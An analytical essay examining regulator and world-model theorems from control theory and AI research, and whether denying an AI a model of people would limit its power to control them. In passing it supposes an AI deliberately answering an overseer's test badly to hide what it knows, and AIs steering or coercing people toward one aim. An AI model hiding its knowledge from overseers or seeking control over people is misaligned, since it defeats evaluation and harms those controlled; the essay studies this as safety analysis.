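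The dial example supports the word "trivial." Without the reset button there are 27 possible rules for turning the dial, and every one of them makes the action a function of the position. This is true even of the rule of turning it one click from every position, which achieves nothing. Only three of the 27 bring the entropy to zero. A bad regulator can therefore be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense as easily as a good one, so the fact that a regulator is such a model is no evidence of how well it works.

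Even when the function $h$ is informative, the theorem describes only how a regulator's outputs relate to its inputs. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stresses that this implies nothing about the regulator's internal structure, except that it must produce that behaviour. A card listing the number of clicks for each of the three positions would be enough to regulate the dial. Conant and Ashby go well beyond this in their closing discussion, where they write that success in regulation implies that "a sufficiently similar model must have been built". Their proof shows that a successful regulator can *be* a model in their sense, but not that anyone built one or that the regulator *has* one.

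Another criticism is that the theorem assumes the regulator can see the system's whole state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits. The theorem doesn't apply if the regulator sees only the first five. Nobody sees the whole state of another person's mind, so this excludes most of the cases that matter for controlling people. Li and colleagues admire the spirit of the 1970 paper, but they think it relies on premises that are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings" and don't find it immediately useful for studying neural networks.

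The extended theorem partly answers this complaint. In it, the regulator acts on an observation, X, that may reveal only part of the system's state, and chance can also affect the outcome. A regulator that minimises entropy without needless randomness is a function of X, and it responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the system's state. For example, if the probabilities of what a customer will buy are the same whether the customer wears a red coat or a blue one, the best regulator in a shopkeeper's position would treat the two customers alike.

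Such a regulator behaves as if it first works out how likely each state is and then acts on those probabilities alone, which is closer to what people usually mean by using a model. But again, only the behaviour is equivalent, and the function may still give the same action for every observation. Wentworth had already proved a similar result for regulators that maximise expected utility, and went on to prove a stronger theorem that a regulator must store a model if certain extra conditions hold.

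### Steady outcomes and good outcomes

Other critics object to entropy as a measure of success. In the comments on the extended theorem, one reader writes that minimising the entropy of outcomes "says nothing about where the mean of that distribution should be". For example, a control tower that closed the runway every day would produce outcomes with very low entropy, but no aircraft would land.

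To their credit, Conant and Ashby were open about this choice. They set out three standards, said which one they would use, and admitted that a mathematician could construct cases in which the standards give different results. Another reasonable point, from the reply to the reader's complaint, is that reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal even though it isn't sufficient. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25°C by letting the room range anywhere from −25°C to 75°C, but a better one would keep it close to 25°C.

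The theorem's conclusion also holds when a goal replaces entropy. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* restates the problem with a set of good outcomes, or with a number for how good each outcome is, and the best action can still be a function of the state. This hardly needs a proof, because in each state the regulator can take an action with the best outcome, picking one if several are equally good.

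Entropy makes the problem slightly harder, because the best action in one state depends on what happens in the others. Turning the dial one click from every position makes the outcome certain for each position, but the outcomes vary so much between positions that the entropy is 1.58 bits. Conant and Ashby's lemma therefore has to cover the probabilities of outcomes across all the states. The critics are right that low entropy isn't the same as success, but correcting the definition makes the theorem more obvious without adding to what it shows about models.

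When Conant and Ashby compare regulators, they hold the probabilities of S fixed. They allow these probabilities to change slowly over time, in which case the function $h$ changes with them, but not in response to the regulator's own policy. This assumption matters more for people than for dials, because people do respond to the policy. If a guard always checks the back door at midnight, a burglar can learn the routine and come at one. The guard may do better by choosing the times at random, and then the randomness isn't needless. The lemma fails here because it shifts probability from one action to another, assuming everything else stays the same. An optimal regulator of people who adapt to it might therefore not be a function of their state, even in the weak sense of the theorem.

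### A controller that cannot see the system

An argument about the effects of ignorance has to use the theorem's contrapositive, which is that if a regulator's actions are not a function of the system's state, the regulator is either not optimal or needlessly random.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI will fall short of the best possible outcomes if a designer prevents it from getting any information about S. If the AI takes the same action every time, its action is still a function of the state, so the contrapositive doesn't apply and the AI may or may not be optimal. If the AI varies its actions for reasons unrelated to S, those actions count as random in the theorem's terms. The contrapositive then applies, but the AI might still get the best possible outcomes, with some unnecessary randomness in its actions.

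The designer can get one by adding the premise that, in the table ψ, no single action does as well as the best rule that responds to the state. An AI that knows nothing about the state then can't be optimal. The dial without the button satisfies this premise, and an AI ignorant of the state does worse there by the full 1.58 bits. (Ashby's earlier law of requisite variety concerns how large this loss must be in general.) With the button, the premise fails, and an ignorant AI can do as well as an informed one. The theorem takes the table as given, so it can't be used to decide which of the two dials is more like the control of people.

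The extended theorem gives the same answer by a different argument. If an AI's observations carry no information about S, the probabilities of S are the same whatever it observes, so its best strategy is to take the same action every time. Whether that is good enough depends on which actions are available to it.

The designer also has to decide what kind of knowledge to withhold. One kind is knowledge of S, the current state of the system, which for a salesman might include his customer's budget. The other is knowledge of ψ, the table that describes how outcomes depend on states and actions, such as how customers with a given budget respond to a discount. Much of what people call psychology is knowledge of ψ. An AI that could see everything about its customers but had no idea how they would respond might do very badly. The theorem doesn't cover regulators that lack this knowledge, because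 it concerns how the best regulator behaves and not how it came to behave that way.

The theorem also concerns optimal controllers, while someone who controls people usually aims only for a range of acceptable outcomes. That aim is much closer to the set G that Conant and Ashby dropped than to minimal entropy. A government that imposes a curfew wants everyone indoors by nine and may not care whether they then cook, argue or sleep. The entropy of what people do could stay high even if the government got everything it wanted. A defender of the theorem could reply that the outcome should have only two values, indoors and outdoors, and that the entropy would then be zero. That is fair, but defining the outcome this way also makes the government's task much easier, since locking a single gate might be enough.

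Even with entropy as the measure, a controller can do well without being optimal. Suppose there is no reset button, and chance leaves the dial at 0 with probability 0.98 and at each of the other positions with probability 0.01. If a regulator never observes or moves the dial, the outcome will be 0 in 98 cases out of 100, and its entropy will be about 0.16 bits. A regulator that observes the dial can reduce this to zero, so the first regulator is not optimal, but for most purposes the difference would hardly matter. An AI with a good model of the population but no models of individuals could be in much the same position if most people responded to it in the same way.

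The theorem applies only to optimal controllers, so it doesn't limit how close to optimal any other controller can come. To support withholding models from an AI, a theorem would have to cover controllers that fall somewhat short of optimal and show that they need information about people that a designer could actually keep from them.

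## Later theorems that do require a model

Two later theorems come closer to supporting the argument, because in both the controller must hold information about the system, not merely behave like a function of it. John Wentworth published one in 2021, and a group at Google DeepMind published the other in 2025. In both, the controller needs a model because it may have to serve a range of goals.

### What a limited memory has to keep

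*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) changes the 1970 problem so that the regulator has to remember something. The regulator first receives data, X, about the system's state, S. Because storage takes resources, it keeps only a summary, M. Later it receives more information, Y, which determines its goal, and it chooses its action from M and Y alone. Wentworth also replaces entropy with expected utility, so each outcome has a score and the best regulator gets the highest average score.

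What the best summary contains depends on the *posterior*, $P(S \mid X)$, which is the probability of each possible state given the data. The argument has three steps:

1. If two sets of data give the same posterior, they call for the same action whatever the goal turns out to be, because the data matter only for what they reveal about the state. The regulator loses nothing by storing the same summary for both.
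2. If they give different posteriors, and the best action differs for at least one possible goal, the regulator must store different summaries. Otherwise it would act the same way in both cases when that goal came up, and would be wrong in at least one of them.
3. Since storage is costly, the best summary drops every distinction that it can drop without loss.

It follows that

$$M(x) = M(x') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(S \mid X = x) = P(S \mid X = x').$$

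The summary is therefore the posterior in some code, and anyone with the key could read off how likely each state is.

The second step needs a condition on the goals. For every pair of different posteriors, at least one possible goal must have different best actions. The same goal can do this for many pairs, but a single goal will rarely do it for all of them. (Wentworth also assumes, to keep the proof simple, that there is only one best strategy.)

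### An example with two states and two goals

A small hotel has a night porter and a day porter who never meet. The night porter watches the guest in room 12 and leaves a card about her. In the morning the manager gives the day porter one of two jobs, and the card is the day porter's only information about the guest. The two porters together are the regulator, and the card is its memory.

The guest is either an early riser, who is awake at seven and out by eight, or a late riser, who sleeps until noon. If the job is to clean her room, the day porter can send the cleaner at eight or wait until noon. Cleaning an empty room at eight scores 1 point, waking the guest loses 3, and waiting scores 0. If $p$ is the probability that she is an early riser, sending the cleaner at eight is better than waiting when $p - 3(1-p) > 0$, so when $p > 0.75$.

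If the job is to give her a message, he can knock at seven or leave it at the desk. Knocking scores 3 points if she is an early riser and loses 1 if she is a late riser, while leaving it at the desk scores 0. Knocking is better when $p$ is above 0.25.

The night porter sees one of three things, all equally common:

| What the night porter sees | Chance of an early riser | Best action if cleaning | Best action if delivering |
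|---|---|---|---|
| She orders an early breakfast | 0.9 | Clean at eight | Knock |
| She goes quietly to bed | 0.5 | Wait | Knock |
| She comes in at three | 0.1 | Wait | Leave at desk |

No two rows have the same pair of best actions, so the night porter needs three different cards. Suppose he uses the same card for the first two rows. The chance of an early riser given that card is 0.7, so the day porter should wait before cleaning. The hotel then loses 0.6 points on average each time the job is cleaning and the guest had ordered an early breakfast.

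Even if the cards were just red, amber and green, with no numbers on them, they would still carry information about the guest and change with the evidence. The regulator therefore *has* a model of her, which the 1970 theorem could not show.

If the manager only ever asks for cleaning, two cards are enough, because the last two rows now have the same action. The information on the card falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92, and the cards could just read "clean at eight" and "wait". If the hotel also hires a cleaner so quiet that she never wakes anyone, the porters don't need cards.

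Even with two jobs, the night porter doesn't need to record the exact probability. If he had a fourth kind of evidence, which made the chance of an early riser 0.6, he could use the same card as for 0.5, because the best action for each job is the same. He would need a new card only if he had a third job whose best action changed between 0.5 and 0.6, so more varied goals require a finer model.

### How much this proves

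A graduate student's reply, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, calls results of this kind nearly trivial. To score well, a regulator needs only the information that affects its score, so it could learn how well each way of behaving will turn out without describing the system. Many programs that learn by trial and error work like this. Wentworth replied that he agreed about the 1970 theorem and, at least somewhat, about his own.

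The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its condition on goals. If every distinction matters to some goal, a regulator that must be ready for all the goals has to keep every distinction. The condition is still useful because one can check whether a real controller meets it, and a language model comes fairly close. Its training text corresponds to X, its learned parameters to M and a user's later request to Y. Its developers don't know what people will ask, so training favors keeping whatever might help with the next request, including a great deal about people.

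Wentworth's theorem covers only optimal regulators, a weakness it shares with the 1970 theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the conclusion to agents that make mistakes. Nayebi measures performance by *regret*, the fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a regret of 0.25.

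Suppose that an agent has to bet on whether a customer will come back. After one history the chance is 80%, and after another it is 20%, but the customer looks the same in both cases when the agent places its bet. If the agent's memory has merged the two histories, it can win only half its bets on average, though a better memory would let it win 80%. Its regret is therefore at least 0.375. In general, for chances of $\tfrac12+\gamma$ and $\tfrac12-\gamma$, the average regret is at least

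$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

where $q$ is how often the tests involve a merged pair like this one. If only one test in ten does, the guaranteed loss in the example drops to under 4%. An agent that doesn't need to be perfect can therefore get away with forgetting things that rarely matter.

In the hotel example, the regulator had to remember something about the guest, but the rules for scoring its actions already included how guests react to a knock. This information is part of the table ψ, which Wentworth, like Conant and Ashby, takes as given.

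### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider the opposite situation, in which the agent sees the state of its environment at every moment. They ask whether the agent must know how the environment will respond to its actions. The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. They define a *world model* as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limit on the error. One such probability might be the chance that a driver who sees a "delays ahead" sign turns off the main road.

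A goal in their framework is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The *goal depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence, so fetching a parcel, carrying it upstairs and ringing the bell has depth three. They assume the agent's regret is at most δ for every goal up to some depth $n$. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

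The proof gives a procedure for recovering the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose three drivers in ten turn off when they see the sign, and an experimenter wants to find out whether the agent knows this. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button, then show the sign to ten drivers and have at most $k$ turn off, or it can press the right button, then do the same and have more than $k$ turn off. Pressing a button commits the agent to one alternative, and the experimenter repeats the test with different values of $k$.

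The best agent presses the right-hand button when $k$ is 2, because "more than two" has a 62% chance, and the left-hand button when $k$ is 3, because "at most three" has a 65% chance. From this switch at three out of ten, the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.3 without looking inside the agent. With a thousand drivers, the agent would switch very close to 300, and the estimate would be much more precise.

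A worse agent may switch in the wrong place, but only within limits. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the less likely alternative only when that is at least half as likely as the other. With ten drivers it could then switch at two, three or four. Richens and colleagues prove that if $p$ is the true probability, the experimenter's estimate of it is never off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

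For the drivers, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.007 at depth 10,001. With δ = 0.9, the limits at the same depths are 0.2 and 0.02. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible must have an accurate model if it does so on deep enough goals. This greatly improves on theorems about optimal regulators. The agent can still be ignorant of rare events, because a small absolute error allows it to treat a response with a probability of one in ten thousand as impossible.

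Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure on agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in an invented world with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, but the procedure still worked because their average regret was low. The agents planned with an explicit model that the experimenters had built in, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent designed without one will acquire it.

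The procedure is a little like the test Garrabrant lacked for whether an AI has a human model. An overseer could offer an AI similar choices about people and check whether its answers match how people behave. Accurate answers could show that the AI has a human model, but inaccurate ones would be much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know its world well but plan badly, and the procedure can then miss what it knows. An AI could also answer badly on purpose to hide its knowledge.

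### Agents with one-step goals

The error bound is uninformative for agents whose goals have only one step, and a second theorem shows that no other procedure would do better. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next action, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by describing a world in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is perfect and the probabilities could be anything from zero to one.

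They conclude that such an agent doesn't need a world model. This is right by their definition of a world model, but the agent may still need to know something about people. If its only goal is to get the next driver to turn off, it needs to know whether a sign works better than a shout, but not whether the sign works on three drivers in ten or nine in ten. A ranking of actions by how well they work on people is a crude model of people, but it could be enough to swindle them.

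The DeepMind work grew out of *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proved that an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned what causes what in it. An agent needs less knowledge to pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. For example, if shops are full on days when people are cheerful, an agent can plan around this pattern without knowing the reason for it. But if the council limits the number of shoppers, the agent has to know whether crowds cheer people up or cheerful people go shopping. An AI that had to keep control of people through wars, recessions and changes of government would need this kind of causal knowledge.

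### Extensions and limits

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent that sometimes acts at random still needs a model as long as δ is below one half. The proof fails at one half because an agent that picks between two alternatives by tossing a coin always has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices carry no information.

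Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that doesn't randomise, so an agent doesn't have to be good at everything for its choices to reveal its model. The experimenter might offer the agent a choice between having one driver turn off and having several in a row carry on. If three drivers in ten turn off, the best agent prefers three in a row carrying on (34%) to one turning off (30%), but prefers one turning off to four in a row carrying on (24%).

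People differ from the environments in these theorems mainly because nobody can see their whole state. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. He acknowledges that this extension is odd, because its test goals concern the true state of the world and an agent can therefore achieve one without noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the true probabilities. For example, an AI that aims to see a high approval rating on a screen might need to predict only what the screen shows.

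Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* proves something closer to this. If an experimenter can restart the environment and recreate the same situation, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must be able to predict what it will observe. Nobody can restart a person, but a company can begin the same conversation with thousands of similar customers. Even then, the model concerns what people visibly do, so the agent might predict a customer's signature without representing any of her reasons for signing.

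In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to some depth. They prove that if an imperfect agent looks only at the current state, then for any limit on regret short of total failure, its regret will exceed that limit on some deep enough goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using only goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition. An agent can be reliable on those goals, and they write that it often succeeds "despite having a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics". Nayebi likewise points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep distinctions in memory that its goals never test.

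This supports the idea that a designer could withhold a model of people from an AI. An AI whose goals only concern proteins can have very accurate knowledge of proteins and none of people, and these theorems give no reason to expect otherwise. They don't show that it will stay ignorant of people, since it may pick up knowledge that its goals don't require.

The test goals also make the agent commit with its first action, before it has seen how anything responds. An AI that could experiment on drivers for an afternoon might start out knowing nothing about them and finish with a good estimate of how they respond. The theorems show what an agent must know by the time it is competent, which may be long after its designer releases it.

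Richens and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. But people's responses change as they learn. And because death is irreversible, the theorem as it stands doesn't cover environments in which an AI can kill people.

### Many aims and one aim

Suppose the states describe what people are doing and the actions are whatever an AI can do or say to them. Setting aside the doubts about the assumptions, an AI that could bring about almost any long sequence of human behaviour on request would have to have information that predicts that behaviour well. A ban on personal files wouldn't keep the AI from having such information, since a figure such as three drivers in ten is part of a model of a population.

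An AI with one fixed aim may need to know much less about people. If it only has to keep everyone off a bridge, it can raise the bridge. It doesn't need to know how many people would have obeyed a sign, and learning this wouldn't strengthen its control. The comparison suggests that a bar on modelling people would limit how many different outcomes an AI can produce (the *flexibility* of its control) more than how reliably it can produce one of them (the *strength* of its control). This is roughly right, with exceptions on both sides.

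An AI barred from modeling how people choose could still have some flexible control over them. The goals in the 2025 proof specify the means as well as the end: the agent must show the sign and then have more than three of the ten drivers turn off. Someone who wants to control traffic usually cares only about where the cars go. With a barrier and a counter, an AI could send three cars down the side road today and seven tomorrow without knowing how drivers respond to signs. It would fail the experimenter's tests but still control where the drivers went. Pursuing varied aims requires a model of how people choose only when the outcome depends on their choices, as it does with persuasion and incentives.

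A single aim can also require a lot of knowledge. The hotel's porters needed almost one bit of information about the guest even when cleaning was their only job. Persuading one suspicious customer that a shop's prices are fair is also a single aim, and it might take more knowledge of people than directing a city's traffic. The theorems don't establish how much knowledge a single aim requires, because they concern agents with many goals.

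An AI with a single aim may also have to remember almost as much about people as one with many aims. In Wentworth's theorem, Y can be any later news that changes which action is best, not just an instruction. An AI that only wants to keep a bridge closed might find that people cut its cables, bribe its maintenance crew or take its owner to court, and each of these calls for a different response. How much it needs to remember depends on how far its first move prevents resistance. If it has demolished the bridge, for example, it doesn't have to defend the closure.

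Barring an AI from modelling people would therefore limit a general assistant the most, because it has to help with whatever its users want from other people. It would have much less effect on an AI with one simple aim and the physical means to achieve it, such as Kumar and Garrabrant's runaway puzzle-solver.

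## Thermostats and doorstops, which regulate with little or no model

A room heater only has to keep a room at a set temperature, and by the 1930s engineers knew how to build one that does this in almost any room without a built-in description of the room.

### Heating an unknown room

Suppose the temperature of a room, $x$, changes at the rate

$$x' = -ax + u + d.$$

The heater supplies heat $u$. The room loses heat faster when it is warmer, and $a$ measures how easily it does so. The term $d$ covers everything else that warms or cools the room, such as sunshine or a draught. With the heater off and $d = 0$, the room would cool to 0°C. The controller has a thermometer and a target of 20°C, but no information about $a$ or $d$.

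*Proportional control* supplies heat in proportion to the error, which is the gap between the target and the temperature. If it supplies 9 units of heat per degree of error, then $u = 9(20 - x)$, and the temperature stops changing when

$$-ax + 9(20 - x) + d = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{180 + d}{a + 9}.$$

For $a = 1$, the room settles at 18°C when $d = 0$ and at 17.5°C when $d = -5$. It can't settle at 20°C in either case, because the error there would be zero and the heater would be off. Supplying 99 units per degree of error would raise the room to only 19.8°C when $d = 0$.

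*Integral control* adds up the error over time. The heat changes at the rate $u' = k(20 - x)$, where $k$ is a positive number, so it rises while the room is too cold and falls while the room is too warm. The heat stops changing only when the room is at 20°C, so if the room's temperature settles, it settles there, whatever the values of $a$ and $d$. The heat is then $20a - d$, which for $a = 1$ is 20 units when $d = 0$ and 25 when $d = -5$.

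It remains to show that the room does settle. Write $e$ for $x - 20$. If $d$ is constant, the two equations combine into

$$e'' + ae' + ke = 0,$$

which also describes a weight on a spring with friction $a$. Any positive friction makes the swings die away, so integral control works for any positive $a$.

The choice of $k$ matters more with real heaters. In the lecture *Integral action*, Boyd uses a heater whose effect passes through three successive lags, and finds that a $k$ of about 2 is right. A value of 0.2 is slow, a value of 8 makes the temperature swing back and forth, and above about 8.9 the swings would grow. The engineer therefore needs to know roughly how quickly the heater acts and whether it warms or cools the room. If someone wired the heater to cool the room instead, integral control would cool it further and further.

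Such a controller has little or no model of the room. A proportional controller has no memory, so it can have little more than the current thermometer reading. An integral controller stores one number, the current heat, which carries information about the room and changes with evidence. But that number doesn't describe the room very well, because a value of 25 units fits both a room with $a = 1$ and a cold draught and a leakier room with $a = 1.25$ and no draught.

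Some writers count even a thermostat's temperature reading as a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper about consciousness, states that a thermostat "contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense". Richard Kennaway, in *Without models*, an online essay, replies to this sort of claim that a thermometer contains the same model but doesn't control anything. The thermostat works because it has a rule for turning the heating on and off, and the rule doesn't represent anything. Several commenters objected that any mutual information between a controller and its surroundings should count as a model, or that the thermostat works only because its designer had one. Kennaway agreed about the designer but said the designer's model stays with the designer. This matters more for the argument about AI than how "model" is defined, because a developer who searched the finished thermostat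 for a description of how rooms respond to heat wouldn't find one to remove.

### The internal model principle

Control theory does have a rigorous result about when a regulator must contain a model. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, considered regulators that keep working when the properties of the controlled system change slightly. They proved that such a regulator needs feedback from the quantity it regulates and a model of "the dynamic structure of the exogenous reference and disturbance signals". This is a model of how targets and disturbances from outside behave over time, not a model of the room.

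For a constant draught, the model is just the integrator, the part that adds up the error. When the error is zero, the integrator holds whatever value it has reached, so it can generate any constant signal. Wonham (2018) gives this as the familiar example in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. Feedback with the right internal model can bring the error to exactly zero with a moderate reaction, whereas feedback alone must react very strongly just to make the error small. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* likewise concludes that the controller can get by with a model of the reference signal "and no further".

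Now suppose the draught $d$ swings between −5 and 5 once every 24 hours. If $a = 1$, with time in hours, and the heater supplies a constant 20 units, the temperature swings by 4.8 degrees either side of the target. Integral control with $k = 1$ reduces this to about 1.4 degrees. To remove the swing completely, the controller also needs a part that can oscillate by itself with a period of 24 hours, which is in effect a clock. The controller doesn't need to store how cold the nights are or when the coldest hour comes, because the error adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation.

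The principle requires the clock only if the error must fall to zero. Without the clock, plain integral control with $k = 10$ would keep this room within about 0.13 degrees of the target all day, an error nobody in it would notice.

Exact regulation doesn't always need an internal model either. In *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, Sontag notes that a system whose output isn't affected by disturbances can stay perfectly steady without containing anything that could generate them, as a deep cellar stays cool all summer. Theorems that infer an internal model from exact regulation therefore need an extra condition. For example, Francis and Wonham require that regulation continue when the controlled system changes, and Sontag requires that the output reflect sudden changes in the input. Sontag's example of a system that meets his condition is the bacterium *E. coli*, which adjusts to a constant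 level of a chemical around it. A standard set of equations for this process contains an integrator.

Ruffini notes that the classical principle covers only linear systems, and that nonlinear versions need further assumptions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version by Hepburn and Wonham, which needs four:

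1. The world divides into an environment that produces disturbances, a "plant" (the thing controlled, such as the room) and a controller that observes the plant. Neither the plant nor the controller affects the environment.
2. From any starting point, the system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. While the system is on target, the controller runs by itself, and what happens in the plant makes no difference to it.
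4. Once the system is on target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The third assumption has the controller switch from *closed-loop* control, which acts on observations of the system, to *open-loop* control, which doesn't. Baltieri and colleagues call it "quite a strong assumption". It fails for a heater that must keep a room between 19°C and 21°C while people keep opening the door, because the heater has to go on reacting to the temperature. They find the fourth assumption hard to justify at all. The first three let them prove that the controller behaves as a simplified copy of the whole system, including the controller itself. They need the fourth to show that it copies only the environment. Even then, the model is a mapping that an outside theorist draws between two systems, and the controller may have no separate part that an engineer could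 identify as the model.

Wonham's version also requires detectability. *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language guide, explains this condition as a rule for describing the environment, under which two situations count as different only if the controller eventually behaves differently in them. This rule makes Wonham's conclusion much less surprising, because the description leaves out whatever the controller ignores.

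People violate the first assumption because they respond to whoever is controlling them, whereas a heater doesn't change the weather. The principle therefore can't establish what a controller of people must know. Even where it applies, it requires very little of the knowledge an AI designer would want to withhold. A shop that used it to manage queues would need to model the weekly pattern of busy and quiet days, but not why people go shopping.

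### The doorstop and the detective

The 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues drops these assumptions and covers every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It does this by redefining what it means to have a model.

The setup consists of an agent and its environment, each with its own set of possible states. The agent's state determines its action, the environment responds, and the agent's state then changes according to what its sensors register. An observer picks a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. A *regulating set* is a nonempty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. If one exists, the agent is a good regulator, because a system that starts in the regulating set will always meet the goal.

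A simple thermostat shows how this works. Its switch is on or off, and the room warms by one degree per step when the switch is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The switch goes on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and stays as it is at 20°C. Any temperature from 19°C to 21°C is good. The system then goes round this cycle:

| Switch now | Temperature now | Temperature next | Switch next |
|---|---|---|---|
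| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

The four combinations on the left are a regulating set. A room at 21°C with the switch still on is also good, but it isn't in the set because it will reach 22°C on the next step.

An observer can now read beliefs off the table. In the regulating set, "on" occurs with 19°C and 20°C, so the observer interprets a switch in the "on" position as a belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. In the same way, "off" becomes the belief that the room is at 20°C or 21°C. In symbols, if $R$ is the regulating set, the belief attached to the agent's state $x$ is

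$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\},$$

where $y$ stands for the state of the environment.

Such an assignment is a *consistent belief map* if the beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who believed the room was at 19°C or 20°C and saw the heater running would expect 20°C or 21°C next. If the thermometer then shows 21°C, the switch goes off, and the belief attached to "off" includes 21°C, as it should. That belief also includes 20°C, which the reading ruled out, but the definition allows the agent to forget information.

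According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that are consistent, are non-empty in at least one state, and always imply that the goal is met. The proof is short because the regulating set and the belief map describe the same list of combinations.

An observer has to decide which part of the world is the agent, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. Another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the observer chooses the interpretation.

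They then apply the theorem to a doorstop. Suppose the good set contains every situation in which the door is at least 80 degrees open, and a rubber wedge keeps it there. The wedge has no sensors and only one state, so the observer attributes a single belief to it, that the door is at least 80 degrees open and will still be at the next step. This belief is true and consistent, and it never changes.

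The environment may still be very complicated. If the door opens onto a busy corridor, the environment includes the people who lean on the door, and the theorem lets an observer attribute to the wedge a full model of how they behave. This model is trivial because nothing in the wedge varies with what the people do, and Virgo and colleagues don't think anyone has to take it seriously.

Their contrasting example is a detective who questions witnesses and looks for clues until only one suspect remains. His state changes with the evidence, so the beliefs an observer attributes to him reflect what he knows about the case. If he loses his memory halfway through, he can no longer tell whom he has ruled out, and he may arrest the wrong person. Most regulators fall between the detective and the doorstop.

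The two cases are very different for an AI designer. Withholding information from a detective removes distinctions he needs and may well stop him, but a doorstop has no information to lose. Because the theorem is an equivalence, a designer can remove the doorstop's "model" only by stopping it from holding the door. Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from their theorem that a designer should begin by building a model, which is the conclusion Conant and Ashby drew from theirs.

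### Control by error and control by cause

Conant and Ashby called error control, which the room heater uses, "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". They preferred regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance, like the cow that feels cold air on its skin.

They were right that error control is slower. If a draught suddenly lowers $d$ from 0 to −5, the integral controller with $a = 1$ and $k = 1$ lets the room cool to about 17.3°C and takes about seven hours to bring it back to within a tenth of a degree of the target. A controller with a draught sensor could supply the extra 5 units of heat at once and keep the temperature constant.

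But the second controller needs the value of $a$ to calculate the right amount of heat, $20a - d$. Suppose it assumes that $a = 1$, but someone has left a vent open and $a$ is really 1.25. It then keeps the room at 16°C. It cancels every draught perfectly, but it never corrects the error because it doesn't measure the room's temperature. By Conant and Ashby's standard of minimal entropy, this is flawless regulation, since the outcome is always the same. The integral controller brings the room back to 20°C.

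Control by cause is better when the regulator knows the system accurately, but control by error can be much better when it doesn't. Engineers use error control when they can't describe a system well enough to calculate the right action in advance, which counts against the idea that ignorance of people would prevent an AI from controlling them. Error control leaves a period of error after every change, which a controller can tolerate if it gets more than one try.

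### Raising a price until people respond

The closest thing to integral control of people is a price or penalty that keeps rising until they change what they do. San Francisco sets its parking charges this way. According to SFMTA's *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*, about once a quarter the city's transport agency raises the hourly rate by $0.25 on blocks that average more than 80% full, lowers it by $0.25 on blocks below 60%, and leaves it alone in between. Each block's rate is therefore a running total of past corrections, much like the heat in the integral controller.

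Suppose two blocks both charge $2 and are 90% full. Each 25-cent increase reduces occupancy by 3 percentage points on the first block but only 1.5 on the second, where drivers are richer or have nowhere else to park. Occupancy falls below 80% after four increases on the first block, at $3, and after seven on the second, at $3.75. The agency doesn't need to predict how drivers will respond or find out why the second group pays more. In an earlier trial, SFMTA measured occupancy with sensors in the ground, which detect parked cars but record nothing about their drivers.

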